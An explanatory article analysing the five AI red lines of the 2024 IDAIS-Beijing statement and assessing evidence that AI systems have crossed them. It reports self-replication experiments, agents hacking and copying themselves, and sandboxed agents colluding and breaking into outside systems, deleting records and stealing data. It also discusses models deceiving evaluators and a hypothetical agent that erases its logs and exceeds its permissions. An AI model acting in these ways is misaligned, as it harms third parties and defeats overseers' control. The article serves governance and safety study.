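# The five AI red lines in the IDAIS-Beijing statement of March 2024

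## The Beijing meeting and the case for absolute limits

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), commonly called the Beijing statement, is a short declaration by AI scientists and governance experts from China and the West. It lists five limits, or "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers and regulators about any of these. The signatories agreed on the text at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024.

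The meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings Chinese and Western scientists together to work on the dangers of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first in October 2023. The fifth took place in London in 2026, as Tsinghua University reported in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

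### Who met, and who signed

The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, hosted the Beijing meeting with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants compared research plans and possible regulation on the first day and then agreed on the statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers write that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but name no official and report no promise, so this is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

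Three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, signed the statement: Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton. BAAI's founding chairman, its chairman at the time and its director also signed. Signatories from Chinese industry included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Those from governance included Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter of the organisation Concordia AI, counted 24 signatories that spring; the series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, now lists 25. *AI Safety in China* found the signatures of Zhang Peng and Li Hang striking because neither had voiced much worry about the most advanced systems before. It also pointed out that the statement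 does not bind Zhipu or ByteDance to do anything.

### What makes a limit a red line

Most regulators of dangerous things weigh benefits against risks. Suppose a system brings a benefit B and has a probability p of causing a harm H. A regulator will permit the system when B is larger than p × H, so a large enough benefit can justify quite a lot of danger. Societies accept cars on roughly this basis. A red line removes B from the calculation, so a system that crosses one is prohibited even if it is also very good at finding new medicines.

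The rule still includes the probability p, because no developer can prove that p is zero. The article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's AI policy site in 2025, compares red lines to the rules for nuclear power, where operators must prove that the chance of failure is extraordinarily low before they start a plant. So "absolute" describes how the rule treats benefits, and regulators still have to decide how much certainty to demand.

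The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, define red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Other writers define a red line as a limit whose crossing should trigger a strong response. A working rule needs both a limit that no benefit justifies crossing and a strong response if something crosses it anyway.

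The IDAIS scientists arrived at those halves in two steps. The statement from their first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, had 19 signatories, who recommended "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination" of the AI system and all its copies (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). Before deployment, and also during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross these lines. Russell said more bluntly that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

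The Ditchley Park statement demanded automatic shutdown for systems that crossed red lines, but it did not name any. A regulator who followed its advice in November 2023 would not have known what should trigger a shutdown. The Beijing statement named five red lines in March 2024 but did not repeat the demand for automatic shutdown, turning instead to registration, proof of safety and access to markets.

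In *AI red lines* (World Economic Forum, 2025), which cites the Beijing list, Russell and eight colleagues propose three criteria for a good red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable, and the prohibition should hold across places and times. They concede that some of their own examples fail to meet these criteria. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the asker's intent and existing knowledge. Such advice is also on the Beijing list, so Russell, a founder of IDAIS, has acknowledged in print that at least one of its five red lines does not fully meet these criteria.

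### The reasons in the text, and the reasons from elsewhere

The Beijing signatories give their reasons in one opening paragraph. They write that unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks, meaning risks to the survival of humanity, "within our lifetimes". These risks come from misuse, where people use a system to cause harm, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop it. Both could grow greatly as machines approach or pass human intelligence. The signatories recall that scientists and governments cooperated to prevent nuclear catastrophe in the Cold War, and they propose red lines "as an international coordination mechanism".

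Even if the stakes are high and countries must coordinate, it does not follow that they should coordinate on prohibitions. They could instead share test results, or agree on common engineering standards and let each government weigh the rest. The signatories do not explain why a limit should hold whatever the benefit. They also do not call their lines "non-negotiable", a term that later advocates used, for example in the 2025 article on the OECD's site. The Beijing lines are absolute because of their wording. Each of the five opens with "No AI system should" (or "No AI systems should"), and none makes an exception for a good cause or a trusted developer, although words like "unduly" leave room for judgement about what the line covers.

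The list as a whole is much less rigid than the individual red lines. The signatories call it "non-exhaustive" and promise to build on it at later dialogues as the technology develops. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the next dialogue in Venice in September 2024, asks developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross red lines "such as" those from Beijing.

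One argument for absolute limits, made on the OECD's site, is that fines and criminal penalties can address some harms but cannot deter behaviour that ends in a permanent loss of human control. If that is right, weighing harms against benefits is the wrong method, because it assumes that people will still be around and in charge to correct a mistake. The argument seems fundamental, but it supports the five lines unevenly. It fits a system that spreads copies of itself and evades shutdown. It gives much less support to the line on cyberattacks, which covers harms starting at serious financial loss, because societies recover from such losses.

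Irreversibility is the best reason anyone has given for refusing to weigh the costs and benefits of crossing a red line, but it supports some of the five lines far better than others.

A second argument is that simple prohibitions are easy to agree on. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines describe them as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Xue Lan made a similar argument eight days after the Beijing meeting, in an interview summarised by AI Safety in China. He proposed that international rules concentrate on "bottom lines", as they do in civil aviation, because countries share an obvious interest in not losing control of AI, and that national governments handle the everyday risks. Rival governments will rarely put the same value on B, so a rule that leaves B out avoids that dispute. The campaign's organisers also report that the same six areas of risk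 came up independently at each of their workshops. Three of them (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) overlap with the Beijing list. However, people who attend a workshop on red lines tend to favour them already, and agreeing on an area of risk is much easier than agreeing on the wording of a rule.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* adds that foundational rules set a floor "that no amount of clever argument can override", and that ordinary citizens can invoke them without being experts.

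### What AI researchers made of the idea

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers about red lines. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviews covered AI that automates AI research, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds successively better AI with less and less human input. The study therefore tests the first Beijing line but provides little evidence on the other four.

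Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good response. Field and colleagues don't say in their text how many took each side, and their chart omits anyone without a clear view. Even supporters of red lines saw three difficulties with them.

The most basic problem is specifying a red line. One forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but a harmless system might pass the test and a dangerous one might fail it. "Self-improvement" captures the worry but is very hard to measure, since even software that speeds up other software might count.

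Participants also worried about verification. A researcher at a leading company expected it to be "a nightmare", and some participants thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Timing is also difficult, because a limit set too early blocks useful work and one set too late is no help when people need it. Another company researcher expected that AI might reach a feared threshold without serious consequences, which would make the old limit look "pretty silly". A former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

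Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures to red lines, often before anyone asked. These measures included mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research and more outside visibility into the models it uses only internally. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured measures of this kind. A person can want both reports and red lines, so the findings are compatible, but only the five clearly chose one over the other.

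The study is weak evidence of how many informed people hold each objection, but better evidence of which objections they raise. About one in seven of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field alone worked out the categories for the analysis, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

### How defenders reply

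An article on the OECD's site proposes a way to specify the red lines. Experts would first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them. According to the article, this should work well for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, and less easily for power-seeking. The method looks harder to apply to self-improvement than the article allows, because most of what AI companies now do when they use AI to write code and run experiments falls in the grey area.

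On verification, they put the burden of proof on developers. They write that the developers of today's large language models "[p]robably" cannot meet it, and conclude that developers must then build differently. This is consistent, but it makes the proposal much more restrictive, because a regulator who applied it strictly would keep many existing systems off the market.

The research agenda *AI Red Lines* uses the objection about timing as an argument for setting limits early. There may be no sudden jump between current models and far more capable ones, and no large accident to serve as a warning, so people could pass the point of no return without noticing. A limit fixed in advance guards against this in a way that reports alone do not, because somebody still has to decide that a report is bad enough to act on. This does not resolve the worry about outdated limits, because the Beijing signatories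 promised to add to their list but described no way to remove a red line from it.

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed at both Ditchley Park and Beijing, has since criticised the list. Later in 2024, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues called the five lines "somewhat ad hoc", though also a first step. They prefer to derive limits from the way a catastrophe unfolds, in which something triggers a failure, the AI system fails, and the failure escalates. This gives them four lines: AI must not bypass human oversight, help anyone act against masses of people without their consent, rewrite the rules that run infrastructure, or independently develop technologies that do not benefit humanity. They fit all five Beijing lines under these headings. The derivation is tidier, but it would be far harder to test whether a system is developing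 "technologies that do not benefit humanity" than whether it is copying itself.

Zeng does not appear to have abandoned red lines, although the title of his undated slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, could suggest that he has. In the slides he describes a passage from preventing risk to "optimizing symbiosis" between humans and machines, but he applies the phrase "not enough" to the alignment of AI with human values, not to red lines. In the 2024 paper he and his colleagues treat red lines as an outer safeguard in case a system's own values fail, and they want the lines continually revised as AI advances. He also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as did Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell and Xue Lan.

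## What each of the five lines forbids

The five Beijing red lines forbid three kinds of thing. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid capabilities, since no AI system should "be able to" do these things. The line on power-seeking forbids conduct, since no system should "take actions" to seek power. The line on weapons forbids an effect on people, since no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

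A capability is what a system can do if it tries or if someone asks. A system can therefore breach a capability ban without misbehaving, just as a person can break a law against owning a machine gun without firing one. A system breaches a conduct ban only by doing what the ban forbids, as with a law against shooting people.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes what it does far more than what it can do. Refusals help with the weapons line, because a model that reliably refuses gives nobody any help. They do much less for the three capability bans, because the model keeps the ability and could use it if someone removed the refusals or if it acted unprompted.

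| Red line | Operative words | What crosses it | Word that decides most hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | "be able to copy or improve itself" | Having the ability | "assistance" |
| Power-seeking | "take actions" | An act | "unduly" |
| Weapons | "increase the ability of actors" | A change in what people can do | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | "be able to autonomously execute" | Having the ability | "autonomously" |
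| Deception | "be able to consistently cause" | Having the ability | "consistently" |

### Replication and improvement

The IDAIS signatories wrote that no system should "be able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and ...". They extended this to creating "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The line therefore covers a system that designs and trains its own successor, even if the two share no code.

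If an engineer approves a copy and the system then does all the work alone, that is a breach on the natural reading, because the system needs both approval and assistance. Similarly, under the rule "no entry without a ticket and a passport", a traveller who has only the ticket can't enter. On a looser reading, there is a breach only if the system can copy itself with neither approval nor assistance. But then the copy would be acceptable if a person had helped without knowing it, say by paying a hosting bill.

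The strict reading also fits the words "be able to" better. A system that can copy itself with approval can usually do so without it. Requiring assistance can make the system unable to copy itself alone, for example if a person must enter a key that the system cannot obtain.

This works only if the regulator counts the lock as part of the system. If the regulator looked at the model alone, any model that is good at copying files and starting programs, which are ordinary computing tasks, would probably be in breach. The signatories want to prevent breaches by "developed or deployed systems", so the ban applies before release, but they don't settle whether locks count. It would be reasonable to count a lock only for as long as it is likely to hold, including against thieves who want the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

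The signatories also set no minimum for human assistance. If AI plans, codes and runs a training project and a human types one password at the end, the human has assisted, though barely. This is a bigger problem for improvement than for copying, because improving a system takes many steps and the human share of the work can shrink gradually.

The wording allows two other cases. The approving human can be anyone, so a criminal who helps a stolen model spread meets the literal condition. A system can also build much weaker systems, even thousands of them, without crossing the line.

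### Power-seeking

No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The signatories do not explain why this line bans conduct while other lines ban capabilities, but the choice makes practical sense. An agent that can rent one server can usually rent a hundred, so banning the ability to gain power would outlaw most useful agents.

Without the word "unduly", an agent would cross the line whenever it opened an account. What is undue could be judged by whether the system acquired more resources, access or influence than its task required, or by whether the people responsible agreed. These two tests can give different results. An agent might need administrator rights to finish a job but take them without permission. Another might have its owner's permission to buy whatever it likes, and buy a hundred times the computing power it can use.

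Zeng and colleagues lean towards permission as the test, since they treat human consent as a partial remedy for power-seeking. But they concede that an AI system might gain undue influence over the public, notably through social media, while obeying every formal rule. A regulator would do better to treat a system as having crossed the line if it either lacks human consent or gains undue influence.

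The word "its" limits the line to an AI system's own power. The line does not apply to an obedient system that helps a company or a government seize control of a country, because that increases the owner's power. The limit that Zeng and colleagues set on helping anyone act against masses of people would cover much of this gap. The word "to" narrows the line further, because it suggests a purpose. A chatbot that becomes influential only because millions of people like it has probably not taken actions "to" increase its influence.

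### Weapons of mass destruction

The weapons line depends on a comparison. No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", so a regulator has to ask what a person could do with the system and without it. The difference is often called uplift:

uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success without it)

In an invented case, a biology graduate has a 1% chance of designing a working weapon alone and a 6% chance with an AI system. The increase is only five percentage points, but it makes success six times as likely. The word "substantially" doesn't specify which figure a regulator should use. Given the number of people such a weapon could kill, five points should count as substantial.

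Uplift also varies from person to person, which is why Russell and his colleagues at the World Economic Forum found this kind of limit hard to define. The same answer may greatly improve a beginner's chances without helping an expert. The signatories wrote "actors" without saying which, and a cautious reading is that a large uplift to any realistic group is enough to cross the line. The baseline can also change. If a rival model already gives the same help, a developer can argue that its own model adds nothing, and every developer can make that argument by pointing to the others' models.

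The line refers to "actors" without exempting governments. Read literally, it forbids an AI system that substantially helps an official nuclear laboratory design a warhead, though nuclear-armed states would surely resist that reading.

The word "design" is narrow, because someone with a finished design still has to obtain materials, make the weapon and deliver it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns more broadly that AI could give malicious actors knowledge they need to "develop and use" prohibited weapons.

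The second half of the line fills much of this gap for biological and chemical weapons, because it refers to two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its member states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire such weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids much the same for chemical weapons, and also forbids using them or helping anyone else to do what it prohibits. The line refers to no treaty on nuclear weapons, so it might not cover help with enriching uranium, which is a step in making a bomb but not obviously in designing one.

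Under both conventions, whether a material is legal depends largely on its purpose. A laboratory may keep a small amount of a toxin to develop a treatment, but the same toxin in a weapons programme is illegal. An AI system asked how to make the toxin usually cannot tell which purpose the user has in mind.

The conventions also bind states, so neither software nor private people can strictly violate them, although member states have to pass laws that forbid private people to do the same things. The line is also ambiguous, because "or violate" could describe what actors become able to do or what AI systems themselves do. The first reading, that no system should substantially help anyone do what the conventions prohibit, is more sensible, and Zeng and colleagues adopt it when they restate the line. The one advantage of the second reading is that it would clearly cover a system that made a chemical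 weapon for its own ends, with no human actor to assist.

Regulators could not simply have asked the treaty bodies to decide such cases, because the biological convention, unlike the chemical one, has no inspectorate. Less than two weeks before the Beijing meeting, scientists from all five UN regional groups met in Trieste to simulate a scientific advisory body for the biological convention, using AI as the trial topic. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes the exercise as a "proof of concept".

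### Cyberattacks

Under the cyberattack red line, no AI system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that lead to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The line forbids the ability to cause such harm, even if no harm has occurred.

"Autonomously" could mean that no human ordered the attack or that no human helped to carry it out. The verb "execute" favours the second meaning. A system has executed an attack by itself if a criminal only names the target and the system finds a weakness, breaks in and empties the accounts, but not if the criminal directs each step.

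The cyberattack line therefore leaves out AI that makes human hackers more effective, which SIPRI describes as a "capability uplift" for cybercriminals. Unlike the weapons line, it doesn't cover help to people. This omission is serious because a system that turned thousands of amateurs into competent hackers could comply with all five lines. The scientists who signed the 2026 London declaration gave cyber threats much more attention, and according to Tsinghua University their priorities included stronger safeguards on the most advanced models and protection for critical infrastructure.

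The signatories don't say how large "serious financial losses" must be or whose losses count. A theft of $100,000 might ruin a small firm but go unnoticed at a bank. "Equivalent harm" presumably covers a hospital having to close its emergency department, but how to price stolen military secrets is much less clear. The World Economic Forum's version is a ban on conduct that is easier to apply, since it forbids AI systems to break into computers without authorisation, whatever the damage.

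The choice matters for security teams, which use AI to attack their own networks and find the weak points before attackers do. A system that does this well without supervision could probably do serious damage elsewhere, so the Beijing wording would prohibit it even if nobody misused it. The World Economic Forum's wording would allow it, because the owners of the network have authorised the attack.

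### Deception

The last line forbids a system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross "any of the preceding red lines". It doesn't cover a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund, or one that misleads its designers about a fault unrelated to those lines.

The ban on deception comes last because the other four lines depend on it. To apply them, designers and regulators need to know what a system can do and what it is likely to do, and they learn much of this by testing it. If the system can perform badly on purpose, or behave well only when it detects a test, a reassuring result is very weak evidence. Zeng and colleagues put their own limit on misleading human overseers first for the same reason, calling it the foundation for enforcing the rest, though the order makes no practical difference.

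The signatories' phrase "likelihood or capability" fits the five lines because applying them takes different kinds of information. A regulator applying the lines on replication and cyberattacks needs to know what a system can do, while one applying the line on power-seeking needs to know how likely the system is to seek power.

The word "consistently" sets a high bar. A system that fooled its testers once by luck would not cross the line, which is sensible because complicated software often surprises its makers. But a system that can fool them one time in five is also dangerous if its release depends on the test in which it does so. The signatories don't say how often a system must mislead people to cross the line. Only the heading, "Deception", implies intention. A system that behaved differently under test by accident should also count, because it could still cause its designers to misunderstand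 it, and their mistake would be just as dangerous.

### One agent, five lines

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep its website running. The site slows down, so the agent uses the company's account to rent a server and starts a copy of itself there, although nobody has mentioned copying.

The agent has crossed the replication line, because an instruction to keep a website running is not *explicit* approval of a copy. Strictly, it had crossed the line before it rented anything, because it could already copy itself. It is less clear whether the agent crossed the power-seeking line. One extra server seems proportionate to the task, but the website may have needed only the server, not a second agent.

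If an engineer approves the copy in writing, the agent has behaved properly, but it still violates the replication line because it could have copied itself without the approval. It would comply if it could not start the copy until the engineer supplied a key.

If the agent instead finds an administrator's password and uses it to rent fifty servers, it also crosses the power-seeking line, because it has gone beyond both what it was allowed to do and what it needed. If it breaks into another company's computers to house the copy, the cyberattack line becomes relevant. The victim might lose only a few dollars' worth of electricity, which is not a serious loss, but the line forbids the ability to cause serious losses through unaided attacks, and an agent that can break in on its own may have that ability.

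Suppose next that the agent deletes the record of the copy from its activity log, and its designers conclude that it cannot replicate. The deception line is relevant here, although one false log does not show that the agent can mislead them consistently. If the agent had falsified only the record of how long the website was down, the deception line would not apply.

Suppose the website offers a chemistry assistant, and the copy runs without the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. If visitors can now get substantial help with a chemical weapon, the system has crossed the weapons line, even though the agent was only trying to keep the site up.

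### When the wording changes

Later writers have often paraphrased a ban on a capability as a ban on an action. Field and colleagues quote the replication line without "be able to" or "and assistance". Zeng and colleagues drop "be able to" from all three capability bans in their table of the Beijing lines. Zeng and colleagues probably didn't mean to weaken the bans, because their own first limit is that AI "must not possess the capability" to bypass or mislead human oversight.

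The organisers made the opposite change in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, which describes a ban on developing systems that "can" replicate, improve, seek power or deceive. This wording makes power-seeking a forbidden capability. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels (2024) inserted the same summary into his reprint of the Venice statement.

The IDAIS dialogues have since moved towards red lines on conduct. At Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line". Capability is a warning sign under that proposal, whereas under three of the Beijing lines, having the capability is already a breach. According to IDAIS, the scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 asked for red lines on "actions AI must never take". Concordia AI's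 *Special Edition* (2025) calls these "behavioral red lines".

Translation adds another risk. IDAIS publishes the Beijing statement in Chinese and English, and the two do not match word for word. The English sentence about the Cold War uses "coordination", where the Chinese has *hezuo*, "cooperation". That difference does not affect the five lines, but what they forbid depends heavily on the phrase "be able to", and regulators in both countries would need to agree on its equivalent.

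On the day before the website agent copies itself, it is already in breach of the wording that the signatories agreed in Beijing, but not of the version that Field and colleagues quote, under which its developer could go on selling it.

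## How to judge whether a system has crossed a line

On a literal reading, AI systems had crossed the Beijing lines on replication, power-seeking and cyberattacks by December 2026. Nobody can settle whether they had crossed the other two as written, because the line on weapons development depends on the word "substantially" and the line on deception on "consistently", and the signatories quantified neither. The two parts of the first line must be judged separately, since a system can cross it by copying itself or by improving itself.

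| Red line | What a test would have to show | Verdict on the literal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | The system starts a working, independent copy of itself, and no human carries out any of the steps | Crossed |
| Improvement | The system makes itself better, or builds an equally able system, without human help | Undecidable as written |
| Power-seeking | The system has acted to gain access or resources without consent, or beyond what its task needed | Crossed |
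| Weapons | People get substantially further towards a weapon with the system than without it | Undecidable as written |
| Cyberattacks | The system can do serious damage through an attack that no human helps to carry out | Crossed |
| Deception | The system can repeatedly mislead designers or regulators about the other lines | Undecidable as written |

### Replication

The first claim that an AI system had crossed a red line came from Fudan University in Shanghai in December 2024. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers told two AI systems to replicate themselves and then left them alone. Each system combined a freely downloadable language model, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, with software that let the model type commands into a computer. A trial succeeded only if a second system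 was running at the end, worked like the first and did not depend on it. The Alibaba-based system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Meta-based system in five of ten. Neither system refused in any trial. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own model by mistake.

In March 2025 the same group tested 32 systems, again with ten trials each, and found that 11 could copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The smallest of these used a model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), which fits on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at that size to 70% at 123 billion parameters. OpenAI and Google had tested stronger models and reported little risk, but they had mostly scored separate sub-tasks, while the Fudan group asked each system to carry out the whole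 replication.

One objection to the Fudan result is that the systems copied themselves onto machines that researchers had prepared and given them access to. Outside the experiment, a copy would have to find a computer, pay for it or steal it, and stay there after the owner noticed. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks published in 2025, tests four abilities this would take: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them elsewhere and persisting there. The five leading models tested succeeded at many of the tasks but posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

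Later experiments have removed part of this objection. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), models had to break into the target machine before copying anything. A 27-billion-parameter Alibaba model produced a working copy in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, against 2 of 36 for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. But Opus was installing Alibaba's model, because its own weights stay on company servers, so its score measures skill at copying another model rather than itself. In one demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model spread from its first machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

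The target machines were easy to hack because each had one planted weakness and no defences. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts also doubted that the result matters much in practice, because moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would probably look suspicious.

That reply is weaker for small models on cheap devices that nobody monitors. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic studied replication across household electronics such as television boxes. In their simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process. (GLM-5.2 comes from Zhipu, whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement.) Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.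 Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the usual rate. The tests left out some security steps, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) pointed out, so they probably overstate how well the models would do against real devices.

These points affect how worried anyone should be, but they hardly affect whether a system has crossed the line. The signatories wrote that no system should be able to copy itself, and they didn't require the copy to survive. They made an exception only for copying with both human approval and assistance. Even if the instruction to replicate counted as approval for the Fudan systems, nobody assisted with the copying. One could call the prepared machine a form of assistance, though that is much harder to say of a machine that the model had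 to break into. Safeguards against copying don't change this, because anyone can download these models and run them without the safeguards. The answer is less clear for models that stay on a company's servers, since they may be unable to access their own weights.

### Improvement

The best evidence on improvement comes from companies that use their current models to build the next ones. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

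The line concerns what a system could do without human approval and help, so supervised research can appear to respect it even if the system is capable of crossing it. A company that always supervises the work won't learn whether the system could have done it alone. To find out, it would have to run a complete project without people, from the first idea to the trained model, and check whether the result matched its predecessor. The 26% figure can't replace that experiment, but it suggests that people were still leading most of the work, which is some evidence that Claude could not yet do all of it alone.

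Anthropic had warned of this in a June report. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) summarised the report as saying that AI would soon advance without human involvement. According to Tom's Hardware, models in a test of speeding up training code reached about three times the original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold gain. Models also chose a better next step than the human researcher in 64% of 129 cases, but Anthropic had picked those cases because the human's choice left room for improvement. The report does not separate the gains from AI doing research from those due to more computing power, more data and human-led work.

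Better measurements would not settle whether a system has crossed this line, because the statement doesn't say how much a system must change to "improve itself". Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported that test agents had replaced the model they ran on without being told to. An agent that switches to a better model has arguably improved itself, although that is far from inventing one. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can reproduce and that selection improves them over generations. One method is to train a "child" on the parent's output, which is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model. The line also covers new systems of similar ability, so a tiny model that trains an equally weak successor could count.

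If any improvement counts, AI systems have probably crossed the self-improvement half of the red line on autonomous replication or improvement. If crossing it requires a leading model to build its own successor unaided, there is no public evidence that this has happened.

### Weapons of mass destruction

To measure uplift properly, researchers would give an AI system to one randomly chosen group of novices, withhold it from another and compare how well each group did. They can't ask anyone to make a real weapon, so they use substitutes such as written plans or harmless laboratory tasks. Success at these may not carry over to making a weapon.

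A trial also needs enough participants. In the earlier invented example, a graduate's chance of success rises from 1% to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a trial would need about 210 people in each group. With 50 in each, researchers would expect about three successes with the system and perhaps one or none without it, a difference that could easily be luck. So a small trial that finds no significant uplift does very little to rule out an increase that would matter a great deal.

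The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes how several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models would give such help or that they were safe. A regulator who required developers to prove safety would count this result as a failure, while one who required proof that a system had crossed the line would not.

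More recent reports from developers show attempted misuse and small lapses by models. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" in some tests that involved operating a computer. This help was presumably not substantial, but it shows that the models didn't refuse reliably. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The number of attempts doesn't show how much more people could do with Claude than without it.

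Regulators cannot judge whether a system has crossed the red line on weapons development, even with more data, until "substantially" and "actors" are defined. They must also decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. A model that anyone can download should be tested with its safeguards off, because users can remove them.

### Cyberattacks

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack practice software. The agents were supposed to work separately inside sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, with no internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human told them to do this. According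 to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to several clusters and obtained some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An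 internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

It is unclear whether any of these attacks caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". METR did not examine the extent of the damage, and OpenAI's summary gives no figure for losses. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios count of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most of which caused no known harm outside the companies. If the Beijing line banned harmful attacks, someone would have to measure the losses before judging whether a system had crossed it.

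But the line bans the ability to do serious damage. An agent that can delete a stranger's records or take over a company's live servers could do such damage if it went further or picked a more valuable target. This is an inference, but a small one. It doesn't depend on hundreds of agents pooling their work, because each run in the Claude incidents involved a single agent.

The strongest argument against this verdict is that both companies had switched off their usual protections. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A product on sale might therefore comply if its safeguards count as part of the system. But the line applies before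 release, and the models inside the laboratories did not comply with it.

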